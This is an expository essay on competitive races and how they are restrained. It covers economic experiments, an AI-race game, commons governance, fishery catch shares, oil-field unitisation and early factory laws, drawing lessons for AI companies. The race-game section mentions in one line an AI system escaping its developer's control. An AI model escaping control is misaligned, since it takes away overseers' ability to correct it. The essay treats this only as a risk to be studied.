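One of the 45 teams thinks losing may affect honesty more than competing does. A member of the team writes in The Conversation that its participants played a number-guessing game in pairs and then an individual game that measured honesty. Losers became less honest by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners' honesty did not change. But the team found this only by exploring its data afterwards, and nobody had replicated the result when the article appeared.

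Earlier evidence on winners and losers is discouraging for that idea. Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, tried to reproduce a well-known finding that winners cheat more. They randomly assigned students to win or lose a contest, or not to compete, then let all 259 roll two dice in private and pay themselves according to the total. Honest students would have taken 175 pence on average. Winners took 213, losers 204, and students who had not competed 203, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. A second, online study also failed to reproduce the original finding.

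### Talking, fining and choosing the rules

Even people with ordinary scruples overuse a shared resource when the incentives favour it. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner put students in groups of eight. Each student could invest tokens at a fixed return or in a common-pool resource, whose return per token fell as the group invested more. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another member, and some could do both. The table shows the groups' gains from the resource, as a share of the maximum possible, when members had plenty of tokens to invest.

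| What the group could do | Share of possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once, with a fining system set by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and adopt their own fining system | 93% | 90% |

Talking helped even when nobody could enforce what the group agreed, although promises don't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Fines without talking used up most of the gains they produced, since members had no agreed standard and punished one another freely. The groups that adopted their own fines rarely had to use them, and their members broke the agreement in only 4% of decisions, compared with 42% in groups that talked once and rejected fines. But only a handful of groups made this choice, and those that voted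 for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

People will also pay to punish when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Each unit a student put into a common project returned 0.4 to every member, so contributing it cost the student 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. In some rounds, members could then spend one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed every round so that nobody met the same person twice, so punishers could never benefit if the person they punished behaved better later.

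Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once. Three quarters contributed five units or fewer in the last round without punishment, while more than three quarters contributed at least 15 in the last round with it. The punishers seem to have acted out of anger at free riders, which is a less dependable motive in a company whose directors answer to shareholders.

Punishment takes time to benefit a group. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short games, the cost of punishing used up what groups gained from cooperating. In the long ones, the threat of punishment was usually enough to maintain cooperation after the early rounds, and groups that could punish ended up richer than groups that couldn't.

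Many people who can choose their rules will choose stricter ones only after seeing them work. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 students choose before each of 30 rounds between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to zero. But students who stayed outside the strict group harmed only one another, whereas a company that moves to a country with lax AI rules could still endanger people in countries with strict ones.

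People sometimes use the power to punish against those who cooperate. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, keeping groups of four together for ten rounds. Under the same punishment rule, average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In Athens, Muscat and several other cities, people often punished members who had contributed more than they had, partly in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker disapproval of offences such as tax evasion, but a comparison of 16 cities can't establish whether weak public institutions cause such punishment.

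In most punishment games, players also cannot immediately retaliate against whoever punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis allowed them to in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), and they retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups playing without punishment. States that consider sanctioning a treaty breaker also fear retaliation.

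### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg describe a game they designed about dangerous climate change. Groups of ten people could exchange proposals and pledges and then contribute chips to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them €15. Each person had ten cheap chips and ten that cost €1 each. When a group knew it needed exactly 150 chips, falling one short would bring the full loss, so members had good reason to contribute as long as they trusted the others to do the same. This made it an assurance game, and most groups reached the target.

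Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the giver. Each chip also paid every member 5 cents. A €1 chip therefore returned only 20 cents to the giver, although it was worth €2 to the group of ten. This uncertainty turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, and these groups contributed so little that disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

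In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg later narrowed the range of possible tipping points and found that groups often avoided catastrophe again once the range was narrow enough. Nobody knows at what level of AI capability the risk of catastrophe rises sharply. Research that located this level more precisely could make restraint easier to sustain, even if it didn't make the technology any safer.

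### An AI race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race model like that of Han and colleagues into a game for people. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each person ran a company and raced against one other player. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took their company one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took it 1.5 steps. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

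Unsafe moves also earned more immediately. If one player was unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two safe players earned 1 each. At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on which version the pair played. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

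Two players who were always safe would tie and average 59 points each, from half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds. Two who were always unsafe would have 68 points each before any setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected points, both always safe | Expected points, both always unsafe | Unsafe moves people actually made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 56% |
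| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56% |

Unsafe play is a failure of cooperation when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, but not when it is 10%, because two reckless players then do slightly better than two careful ones. Players are still tempted at the higher risks because a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, one unsafe move would bring only a 10% chance of a setback and would raise a player's expected earnings against an always-safe rival from 59 points to about 99.

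Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither came true. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among coin-toss gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. After seeing the first results, they added a version with a maximum risk of 10%. People made more unsafe moves in that version than in the other two, so risk did have some influence.

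The findings in the paper's title came from exploring the data afterwards. The best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 2.4. That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to roughly 65 to 70%. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

These figures don't prove that one player's recklessness caused the other's, because some pairs may have been more reckless throughout. When an additional analysis accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the link with the rival's last move shrank by more than half and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

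The evidence that falling behind makes players take risks is weaker. After both players had made safe moves, the one who was further behind was more likely to make an unsafe move next, but this was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and barely (p = 0.048). After a player had made an unsafe move against a safe rival, they were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. The rules also gave trailing players a reason other than fear to be reckless. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the extra points from unsafe moves without any risk. A trailing AI company would have no such protection if its system escaped its control.

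Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same game in races of two to five players. Models that made similar numbers of unsafe moves overall could respond quite differently to risk, to their rivals and to their position in the race. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models recalled the rules correctly but lost track of the score or miscalculated what a move was worth, and relabelling the two moves could change their later choices. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against treating such simulations as evidence of strategy or as a substitute for human players.

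### From volunteers to firms and states

The race game's prize was only £2. A larger prize would strengthen the temptation to rush, as it did in the payoff table, though larger losses could also make people more careful. Experiments cannot include a real catastrophe, and in the race game a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, not third parties.

Most of these volunteers were also strangers who decided alone. Executives of rival companies often know one another, hire one another's staff and expect to meet again. This gives them more reason to protect their reputations and more chances to make the kind of agreements that helped Ostrom's groups. But companies and governments decide as groups. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) combined many experiments and found that groups compete more fiercely with each other than individuals do, so results from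 individuals may make restraint look easier than it is.

The race game took less than half an hour, and the players could not change its rules. Outside the laboratory, a company can lobby for weaker rules, move abroad or buy its rival, and a state can leave a treaty. A long contest gives the threat of punishment more time to work, as it did over the 50 rounds of Gächter's experiment, but it also gives the players more time to find a way around the threat.

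The players in Fehr and Gächter's groups also saw exactly what each member had contributed, and the racers saw every move their rival made. The experimenters gave them this information free, and it was always accurate, whereas firms and states can hide what they do.

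## Property rights and shared rules in fisheries, oil fields and village commons

Unlike subjects in an experiment, people who share a pasture or a fishing ground have nobody to tell them what their neighbours take, and their living depends on the outcome. Garrett Hardin expected them to ruin what they shared. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he argued that appeals to conscience would fail because they reward whoever ignores them. He saw private ownership and coercion as the remaining options, and recommended only coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

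In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that managed a shared resource themselves, without dividing it up or handing it to the state. The Swiss village of Törbel has shared a summer pasture under written rules since 1483. A rule of 1517 let each family send up only as many cows as it could feed through the winter, so nobody could buy extra animals in spring and fatten them on the common grass. Villagers counted the cows as soon as they went up, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. The official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine.

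Törbel's fines are coercion that the villagers agreed to, so Hardin and Ostrom were closer in their views than people often suppose. Hardin later wrote that he should have called his subject the unmanaged commons. The remaining dispute was over who could manage a commons. Many of Hardin's readers concluded that it had to be a government or a private owner. Ostrom showed that users sometimes managed one themselves, though she also described communities that tried and failed.

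### Eight principles for a lasting commons

Ostrom looked for rules that the lasting arrangements had in common, but the rules varied too much from place to place, so she proposed eight broader design principles. The irrigation canals around Valencia in Spain, one of her long-lived cases, fit all eight. Farmers on two of these canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules, and the canals' water court still sits.

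| Principle in plain words | How it works around Valencia |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land on particular canals |
| The rules suit local conditions, and people pay in proportion to what they get | Farmers take water in turn, with stricter rules in a drought, and those with more land pay more towards upkeep |
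| Most users can help to change the rules | Farmers on each canal meet and elect its chief officer, the syndic |
| Monitors watch the users and the resource, and answer to the users | The syndic's staff patrol the canal, and the farmer who is next in turn watches the one before |
| Penalties start small and rise with the offence | Fines are usually modest and depend on how serious the breach was |
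| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | The syndics hold a court outside the cathedral on Thursdays, without lawyers, and decide on the spot |
| The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Medieval kings left control of the canals to the farmers |
| In a large system, small groups form part of larger ones | Each canal runs its own affairs, and the syndics decide together when drought rules begin |

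These arrangements work mainly by changing what each farmer expects of the others. A farmer who waits for his turn needs to know that those upstream are waiting for theirs. If one of them cheats, the next in line sees it, the court fines the cheater within days, and the rest have no reason to start cheating too. In terms of the payoff table, the rules lower the reward for cheating. They also make farmers confident that others will hold back, and in an assurance game they need that confidence to hold back themselves.

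Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. Where the information allowed, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its forest, fishery, pasture or irrigation system successfully over the long term.

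Every principle was linked to success, though for the last one, about small groups within larger ones, the link could be chance (p = 0.065). The link was strongest for monitors who answered to the users, with 27 of the 28 cases that had such monitors succeeding, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. Having monitors of any kind was a weaker sign of success, since 10 of the 42 cases that had them failed. Requiring users to contribute in proportion to their benefits was also strongly linked to success. Of the 12 cases with that rule, 11 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 10 without it.

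Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal, studied by Gautam and Shivakoti, that suggest why it matters whom monitors answer to. In one, households paid two guards and supervised them. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected. The villagers had no say over the guards, and many ignored the ban. By the end of the study, people were cutting too much timber there.

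These counts can't prove that the principles cause success. Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers reported, and a researcher who admires a village's forest may also describe its rules generously. The condition of a commons can also affect its rules. In a study they cite of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Commons that collapsed long ago have also left fewer records.

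Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems and leave open whether Ostrom's principles apply beyond a village. Several of their sources found that cooperation weakened when a community became more closely connected to outside markets, partly because people who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the shared resource. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders who were not traditional fishers began competing for the catch in the 1990s, and the conflict turned violent in 1999, when four people were shot. Some critics think the successful communities Ostrom studied worked mainly because their members could all hurt one another, a condition the principles take for granted.

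### The race to fish

In a large commercial fishery, the crews may be strangers from different ports, so governments usually set the rules. Governments often responded to overfishing first by limiting the total catch and closing the season once the fleet reached the limit. This can protect the fish, but it gives every crew a reason to catch as much as possible before the others do.

Suppose two boats share a limit of 100 tonnes and each can land 10 tonnes a day. The season lasts five days and each boat lands 50 tonnes. If one owner fits a bigger engine and lands 15 tonnes a day, the season ends after four days, with 60 tonnes for that boat and 40 for the other. If the second owner then buys the same engine, the season shrinks to three and a third days, and both boats are back to 50 tonnes with an engine to pay for. If the engine costs the same as 5 tonnes of fish, the total limit creates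 a prisoner's dilemma, because each owner does better by buying one whatever the other does, but when both buy, both are worse off than if neither had.

Managers tried to stop the race for fish by restricting vessel length, horsepower, fishing gear or days at sea, but boat owners kept finding something else to improve. According to *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022), fisheries scientists tended to blame the race on greed and short-sightedness, while economists blamed insecure property rights. If the economists were right, the same crews would slow down once they had secure rights.

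A catch share gives them such a right. In the example, if each boat has a right to 50 tonnes, the bigger engine costs as much as 5 tonnes of fish are worth and doesn't increase the boat's catch. Shares are usually percentages of the total limit, so holders also benefit when the fish recover. A holder of 0.1% may land 20 tonnes when the limit is 20,000 tonnes and 30 tonnes when it rises to 30,000.

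Birkenbach, in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"*, calls the Alaskan halibut seasons of the early 1990s the most famous of America's fishing "derbies". Managers opened the main grounds for only two or three days a year, often for 24 hours at a time. A crew that stayed in port during a storm could lose much of its halibut income for the year. Nearly all the fish arrived at once, so processors had to freeze most of it. Catch shares began in 1995, and the season grew to about eight months. Crews could then wait for better weather and sell fresh fish when prices were good.

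Catch shares replace the race to fish, but the state still needs scientists to set the total limit. It also needs inspectors to check landings, because a holder can gain by secretly landing more than the share allows.

### What happened after fisheries adopted shares

Halibut could be an exception, so researchers have compared many fisheries. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe their 2017 study, which matched each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not. They then compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair. If the season lengthened by three weeks in the first fishery and shortened by one week in the second, they would attribute a four-week increase to catch shares. On average, fishers took about a month longer to land 80% of the year's catch.

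The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly for cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones. Crews may have caught the cheaper fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable fish, for which they also held shares. Prices rose less consistently than seasons lengthened. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* reports mixed evidence from 39 US fisheries, with increases mainly for fish that could be sold fresh.

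Slower fishing is also safer. The sablefish season on the US West Coast lasted nine days in 1994 and seven months under catch shares, according to the broadcaster KQED. In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) combined fishing records with weather data to measure how often sablefish crews there set out on days with high winds. The rate fell by 79% after catch shares began in 2001.

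The US fisheries agency's *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (NOAA Fisheries, 2016) adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard in the sablefish fishery fell by 87%. This figure only compares rates before and after the rule change, so better equipment or training may account for part of the drop. Pfeiffer and colleagues later repeated the wind study in eight US fisheries, each with a comparison fishery that had not changed its rules. Risk-taking generally fell, and fell more where the season had lengthened more.

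This is good evidence for the economists' side of the argument about greed. Nobody had made the sablefish crews care less about money. They had gone out in storms because any fish they left would go to someone else, and they mostly stopped once that was no longer true.

It is less certain whether catch shares protect the fish themselves. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, compiled data on 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries met this definition in 2003, and catch-share fisheries were about half as likely to meet it as the rest.

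One objection is that managers may give shares to healthier fisheries, which would have done better anyway. Costello, Gaines and Lynham found that before shares spread, the fisheries that later adopted them had been heading towards collapse much like the others. They also compared fisheries within the same ecosystems or groups of species, and individual fisheries with themselves over time. The matched comparisons left a gap of about 7 percentage points that could reflect which fisheries adopted shares. But they also found that each year under shares lowered the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, roughly the rate at which collapse was spreading elsewhere, so shares appeared to halt the decline.

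Fisheries that adopt shares may also receive better science, stricter limits and more inspections at the same time. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Some Facts About Catch Shares* says that catch-share fisheries tend to get more management effort, and the comparisons by Costello, Gaines and Lynham can't fully separate the effect of shares from the effect of that extra management. They also measured catches rather than fish populations, because no worldwide database of fish stocks existed. Timothy Essington (2010) found that shares in North American fisheries mainly made catches and fish populations steadier from year to year and had less effect on their average levels.

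Costello, Gaines and Lynham also calculated that only 9% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all had switched to shares in 1970. That estimate assumes shares would have worked as well everywhere as in the places that chose them, which were disproportionately Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. But a government that can't enforce a total catch limit would struggle to enforce thousands of individual ones. Costello, Lynham and colleagues acknowledged in a 2010 review, *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, that subsequent studies had both reinforced and challenged the original result.

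### Who gets the new rights

Somebody has to decide who receives the shares at the start. In the Alaskan halibut fishery, the government gave them free to people who had owned or leased boats with recent landings. Deckhands received nothing, even if they had fished for decades, and newcomers had to buy shares from the original recipients.

A fleet that no longer races also needs fewer boats. When the Bering Sea crab fisheries adopted catch shares in 2005, the number of boats catching red king crab fell from about 250 to about 90 in one year. Using fewer boats saves money, and owners who sell or lease out their shares collect part of the saving, but the crews of the boats that stop fishing lose their jobs.

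*The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* reports that average daily pay in those crab fisheries fell slightly for captains, crew and vessel owners, but still compared well with pay in other industries. Inequality between workers and vessel owners declined, and crews' pay became steadier. Vessel owners bore most of the higher cost of leasing shares, which hardly affected the workers. However, the averages for daily pay don't include people who no longer fish.

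Resentment over the first allocation of shares can last a long time, as it did in Iceland. Two fishermen there who owned no shares complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 2007 that permanently favouring the original holders was discriminatory. Governments can reduce such inequality by auctioning shares, reserving some for communities or limiting how much one holder may own. Birkenbach notes that the Pacific groundfish programme included measures against consolidation like that in New England.

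Between 1750 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned England's common fields and pastures into private holdings. Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer, in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2022), found that enclosure raised crop yields but also made landholding more unequal. The private ownership Hardin proposed could make land more productive while leaving some of the people who had used it worse off. A property right can end competition over a resource by giving it to whoever is already ahead, and the people left out have reason to oppose it even when the total gain is large.

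### Why oil companies couldn't agree to stop racing

In most American oil fields, many landowners own land above the same reservoir. Courts applied the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, even if it has flowed from beneath a neighbour's land. A landowner who left oil in the ground waiting for a better price could lose it to a neighbour's well. So each company drilled along its boundaries and pumped as fast as it could.

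This wasted oil as well as drilling equipment. Gas and water under pressure push oil towards a well. When many wells pump too fast, the pressure drops and some of the oil becomes too expensive to extract, or stays in the rock for good. Producers who had nowhere to sell their oil also stored it in open pits and tanks, where it evaporated, leaked or caught fire.

The obvious remedy is joint operation, which the industry calls unitisation. One company runs the whole reservoir and the owners divide the profits by a fixed formula, so nobody gains by pumping first. The field also yields more oil from fewer wells. Yet by 1947, owners had placed only 12 of about 3,000 American fields entirely under joint operation.

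The economists Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap explained this failure in *Oil Field Unitization* (1985). Everyone could gain from a larger total, but the owners first had to agree on their shares. Companies could check one another's acreage, wells and past output, but they could not agree on how much oil remained under each lease or how it would move, because each knew its own land best and had its own engineers' estimates.

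Suppose an oil field would earn two companies 100 in total if they ran it jointly and 80 if they raced to pump it. Company A's engineers think A would get 55 of the 80 in a race, and Company B's engineers think B would get 50. Neither company will accept less than it expects from racing, so they need 105 between them, but joint operation would earn only 100. They therefore race and lose 20 in total, even though both may be sincere. Each also has reason to exaggerate, which makes it harder for either to believe the other's figures.

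A company can also profit by refusing to join, because if most owners agree to slow down and restore the pressure, some of their oil may flow towards the company that stayed out. The seven negotiations that Wiggins and Libecap examined took between four and nine years. Companies often agreed only when a field was old and little uncertainty remained, after competitive pumping had already done much of its damage. Some then left out the most difficult owners and had to spend money protecting the edges of the jointly run area from the wells outside it.

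State governments first tried limiting output. After the discovery of the East Texas field in 1930, so much oil reached the market that the price fell from about a dollar a barrel to little more than ten cents. In August 1931 the governors of Oklahoma and Texas sent troops to shut wells down. Regulators later set quotas to cap total output, but often based them on the number of wells, so companies could raise their quotas by drilling more. Fishing crews responded similarly to a limit on the total catch by buying bigger engines.

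Laws that dealt directly with joint operation worked better. From 1945, Oklahoma let a large majority of a field's owners bind the rest, and in 1951 it lowered the required majority to 63%. Small companies could no longer hold out for a larger share. Texas, where small producers had great political influence, passed no such law. Libecap and Wiggins report in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (1985) that by 1975 jointly operated fields supplied 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's.

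In Wyoming the figure was 82%. Much of that state's oil lay under federal land, where the government encouraged companies to agree on joint operation before they explored. At that stage no company knew whose lease would turn out to be the best, so none had a strong position to defend. Comparing three states can't prove that early agreement made the difference, since the states also differed in geology and in the number of companies per field. But the explanation fits the individual negotiations, where companies argued over who already had the better land.

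This is discouraging for AI companies trying to agree on a common pace. They already have a good idea of who is ahead, and each knows more about its own unreleased models than its rivals do. As in the oil fields, a company could sincerely prefer a slower industry and still reject every formula proposed.

### What the successes had in common

Where property rights or shared rules ended a race, people could measure what each competitor took. Törbel's villagers counted cows, and halibut inspectors weigh fish at the dock. Oil companies could meter what came out of a well, but their negotiations stalled over how to divide the oil still underground. In AI, computing power is easier to measure than capability or new ideas, which is one reason some people propose requiring permits for it.

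Regulators also had to measure the resource. From the early 1980s, Canada gave companies in its offshore Atlantic fleet individual shares of the cod catch. The shares could stop the companies racing one another for fish, but they did not correct the total limit, which was too high because government scientists had overestimated how many cod were left. In 1992 the government had to close the northern cod fishery, and tens of thousands of people lost their work.

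The successful groups also knew who their members were and could keep others out. Törbel denied grazing rights to outsiders who bought land in the village. Catch shares are easiest to run within 200 miles of a coast, where one government can exclude foreign boats. Limiting the hunting of whales and fur seals on the high seas required treaties. Fishers on Chilika Lake could not keep newcomers out. An oil company outside a joint agreement could drain the field its neighbours were trying to preserve.

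Dividing up the prize works only if a share of it is worth having. Half of a halibut quota is worth about half as much as the whole, but second place in a winner-take-most race may be worth very little.

Finally, the damage built up slowly enough for people to notice it and change the rules. The grass on a pasture with too many cows thins over several summers, and a halibut manager who sets one year's limit too high can lower the next. Valencia's farmers have had almost six centuries to revise the rules they wrote in 1435. But Canada's northern cod collapsed before the government acted on the warnings, and by the time oil companies reached an agreement, the oil their race to pump had trapped in the rock was often beyond recovery.

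## Statutory regulation of factories, banks and airlines

A farmer near Valencia could see whether the man upstream was taking water out of turn, but a cotton mill owner in 1820 could not see whether a rival two valleys away was working children for fourteen hours a day. Machinery was expensive and earned nothing while idle, so an owner who sent the children home early earned less on the same investment. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, many factory owners claimed that they had to employ children to stay competitive. Mill owners were too numerous and scattered to police one another, and reformers turned to Parliament.

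### Factory laws with and without inspectors

Parliament first regulated factories in 1802, when it limited apprentices in textile mills, many of them orphans, to 12 hours of work a day. Magistrates had to appoint two unpaid visitors to inspect the local mills, usually a fellow magistrate and a clergyman. An act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under 16 to 12 hours a day, but enforcement still depended on magistrates, who rarely acted unless someone complained. A worker who complained could lose his job, and in some towns the magistrate owned a mill. As Marx noted in *Capital Volume One*, Parliament later barred owners of cotton mills, and their fathers, sons and brothers, from judging factory cases.

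The Factory Act of 1833 created four paid inspectors, who could enter any working mill, question anyone in it and impose fines. In most textile mills, the act banned work under the age of nine, limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week and required them to attend school. Four men couldn't watch some 3,000 mills, so they relied heavily on certificates of age from surgeons and of attendance from schoolmasters. England did not register births until 1837, so surgeons often had to guess children's ages by size, and parents who needed the wages had reason to lie. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) uses surviving certificates to study who worked in the mills.

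Laws without inspectors did much worse. France limited children's hours in 1841 but left enforcement to the goodwill of businessmen. Marx reports that nobody ever enforced the law, and that only one French region had a paid inspector even after 1853. In England, an act of Parliament banned master sweeps from sending boys up chimneys. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Shaftesbury told the Lords in 1863 that about 2,000 boys still climbed because country magistrates refused to punish even clear offences. London, with three million people, had one or two climbing boys.

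Paperwork still affects which rules employers follow. The Economic Policy Institute's *New research reveals how work permits reduce child labor violations* compares American states that require a permit for each young worker with states that don't. The permit states had fewer violations of age limits but about as many of the ban on hazardous work. Every permit form mentions age, but most don't list the forbidden jobs. States that require permits may also be stricter in other ways, but that wouldn't easily explain why only some violations were rarer.

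### The potters who asked for a law

The early factory acts did not cover the Staffordshire potteries. Children there started work at about eight. Some turned wheels by hand, and others carried wet clay into drying rooms heated to 120°F or more. Twenty-six firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent the government a petition that deplored this and asked for a law. They wrote that they could not prevent the harm "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers".

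Marx quoted the memorial as proof that competition prevents even well-meaning employers from holding back. He took it from page 322 of the Children's Employment Commission's first report, published in 1863. Marx dates the memorial to early that year, but the firms probably signed it earlier, because they were asking for a commission of inquiry and one was already at work in 1862. In the 1864 debate on a bill to cover the potteries, according to Hansard, the minister H. A. Bruce said the firms had also given a reason that is missing from Marx's quotation, which was that only some of the employers would consent to an agreement.

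Besides competition, the firms had to contend with the habits of their adult potters, who hired the children themselves. These men often stayed away on Monday and Tuesday, then made up the time with very long days, sometimes working through Friday night. The magazine Once a Week explained in September 1863 that the masters wanted the law because they could not control these men. The commissioners agreed that employers feared unrest if they tried. Even a pact among all the manufacturers might therefore have failed because they could not enforce it in their own workshops.

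The 26 signatories were also leading firms in a district with 180 factories. Once a Week reported that smaller manufacturers could not afford the steam machinery that might have replaced the children turning wheels. A law would have cost those small rivals more, whether or not the large firms intended this. Some of the large firms wanted to go further than the government. The pottery owner and MP William Copeland asked for a complete ban on employing children under ten, whereas the bill let children work half-days from the age of eight and attend school for the rest of the day. Parliament passed the half-time system. Another MP, Charles Adderley, called the factory acts "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

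Mill owners in Blackburn later tried the kind of agreement the potters had thought impossible. By Marx's account, they agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small owners then urged their workers to campaign for a law limiting the working day to nine hours, and promised them money for the campaign.

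### Whether laws or machines reduced child labour

The account so far gives legislators too much credit. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), Clark Nardinelli argued that the British acts hastened a decline in child labor that better machinery and rising family incomes would have brought about anyway. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi, 1994) supports part of this argument. Early mills hired children because adults with no factory experience were not very productive there. As the industry grew, so did the supply of experienced adults, and children's share of the cotton workforce fell significantly before any effective law. Tuttle and Simone Wegge, quoted in the blog post *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2024), date the peak number of child workers to the 1830s and the first enforceable law to 1847.

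If the 1833 act counts as enforceable, the timing fits the reformers' account better, because the share of children in textile mills fell sharply over the next few years. Some of that fall may not be real, since a twelve-year-old whom a surgeon had certified as 13 was no longer counted as a child. The share rose again after an 1844 act let children start at eight and work half-days. Counts of child workers also miss the benefit to children who stayed in the mills but worked shorter hours.

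Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, questions whether Nardinelli's model of individual choice describes how young children came to work in such places. A choice that made sense for a poor father could still harm his daughter, who had no say in it.

American states adopted child labor laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had them with states that didn't. The share of children aged 10 to 15 who worked fell by over 75% between 1880 and 1930. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, tested how much of this decline came from minimum ages for factory work. If a ban on factory work under 14 matters, work should fall among 13-year-olds compared with 14-year-olds in the same state, and this gap should grow by more than in states without a ban. Moehling found relatively little effect in census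 data from 1880, 1900 and 1910.

Moehling had only samples of the census. Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used the complete records, added those of 1920 and 1930, and found large effects. The laws reduced child labour most in big cities and among the children of immigrants and factory workers. In another version of their paper, *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, they report little effect on African American children. Their findings conflict with Moehling's less than they seem to, because many children worked on farms, where these laws seldom applied. A law could work well in Chicago and still explain only part of the national decline.

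A recent reform in Mexico also suggests that a ban can work. *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance* (Kozhaya and Martínez Flores, 2025) studies a 2015 law that raised the minimum working age from 14 to 15 and increased the penalties. It compares children whose birthdays fell on either side of the cut-off and finds that the ban reduced employment among those it covered.

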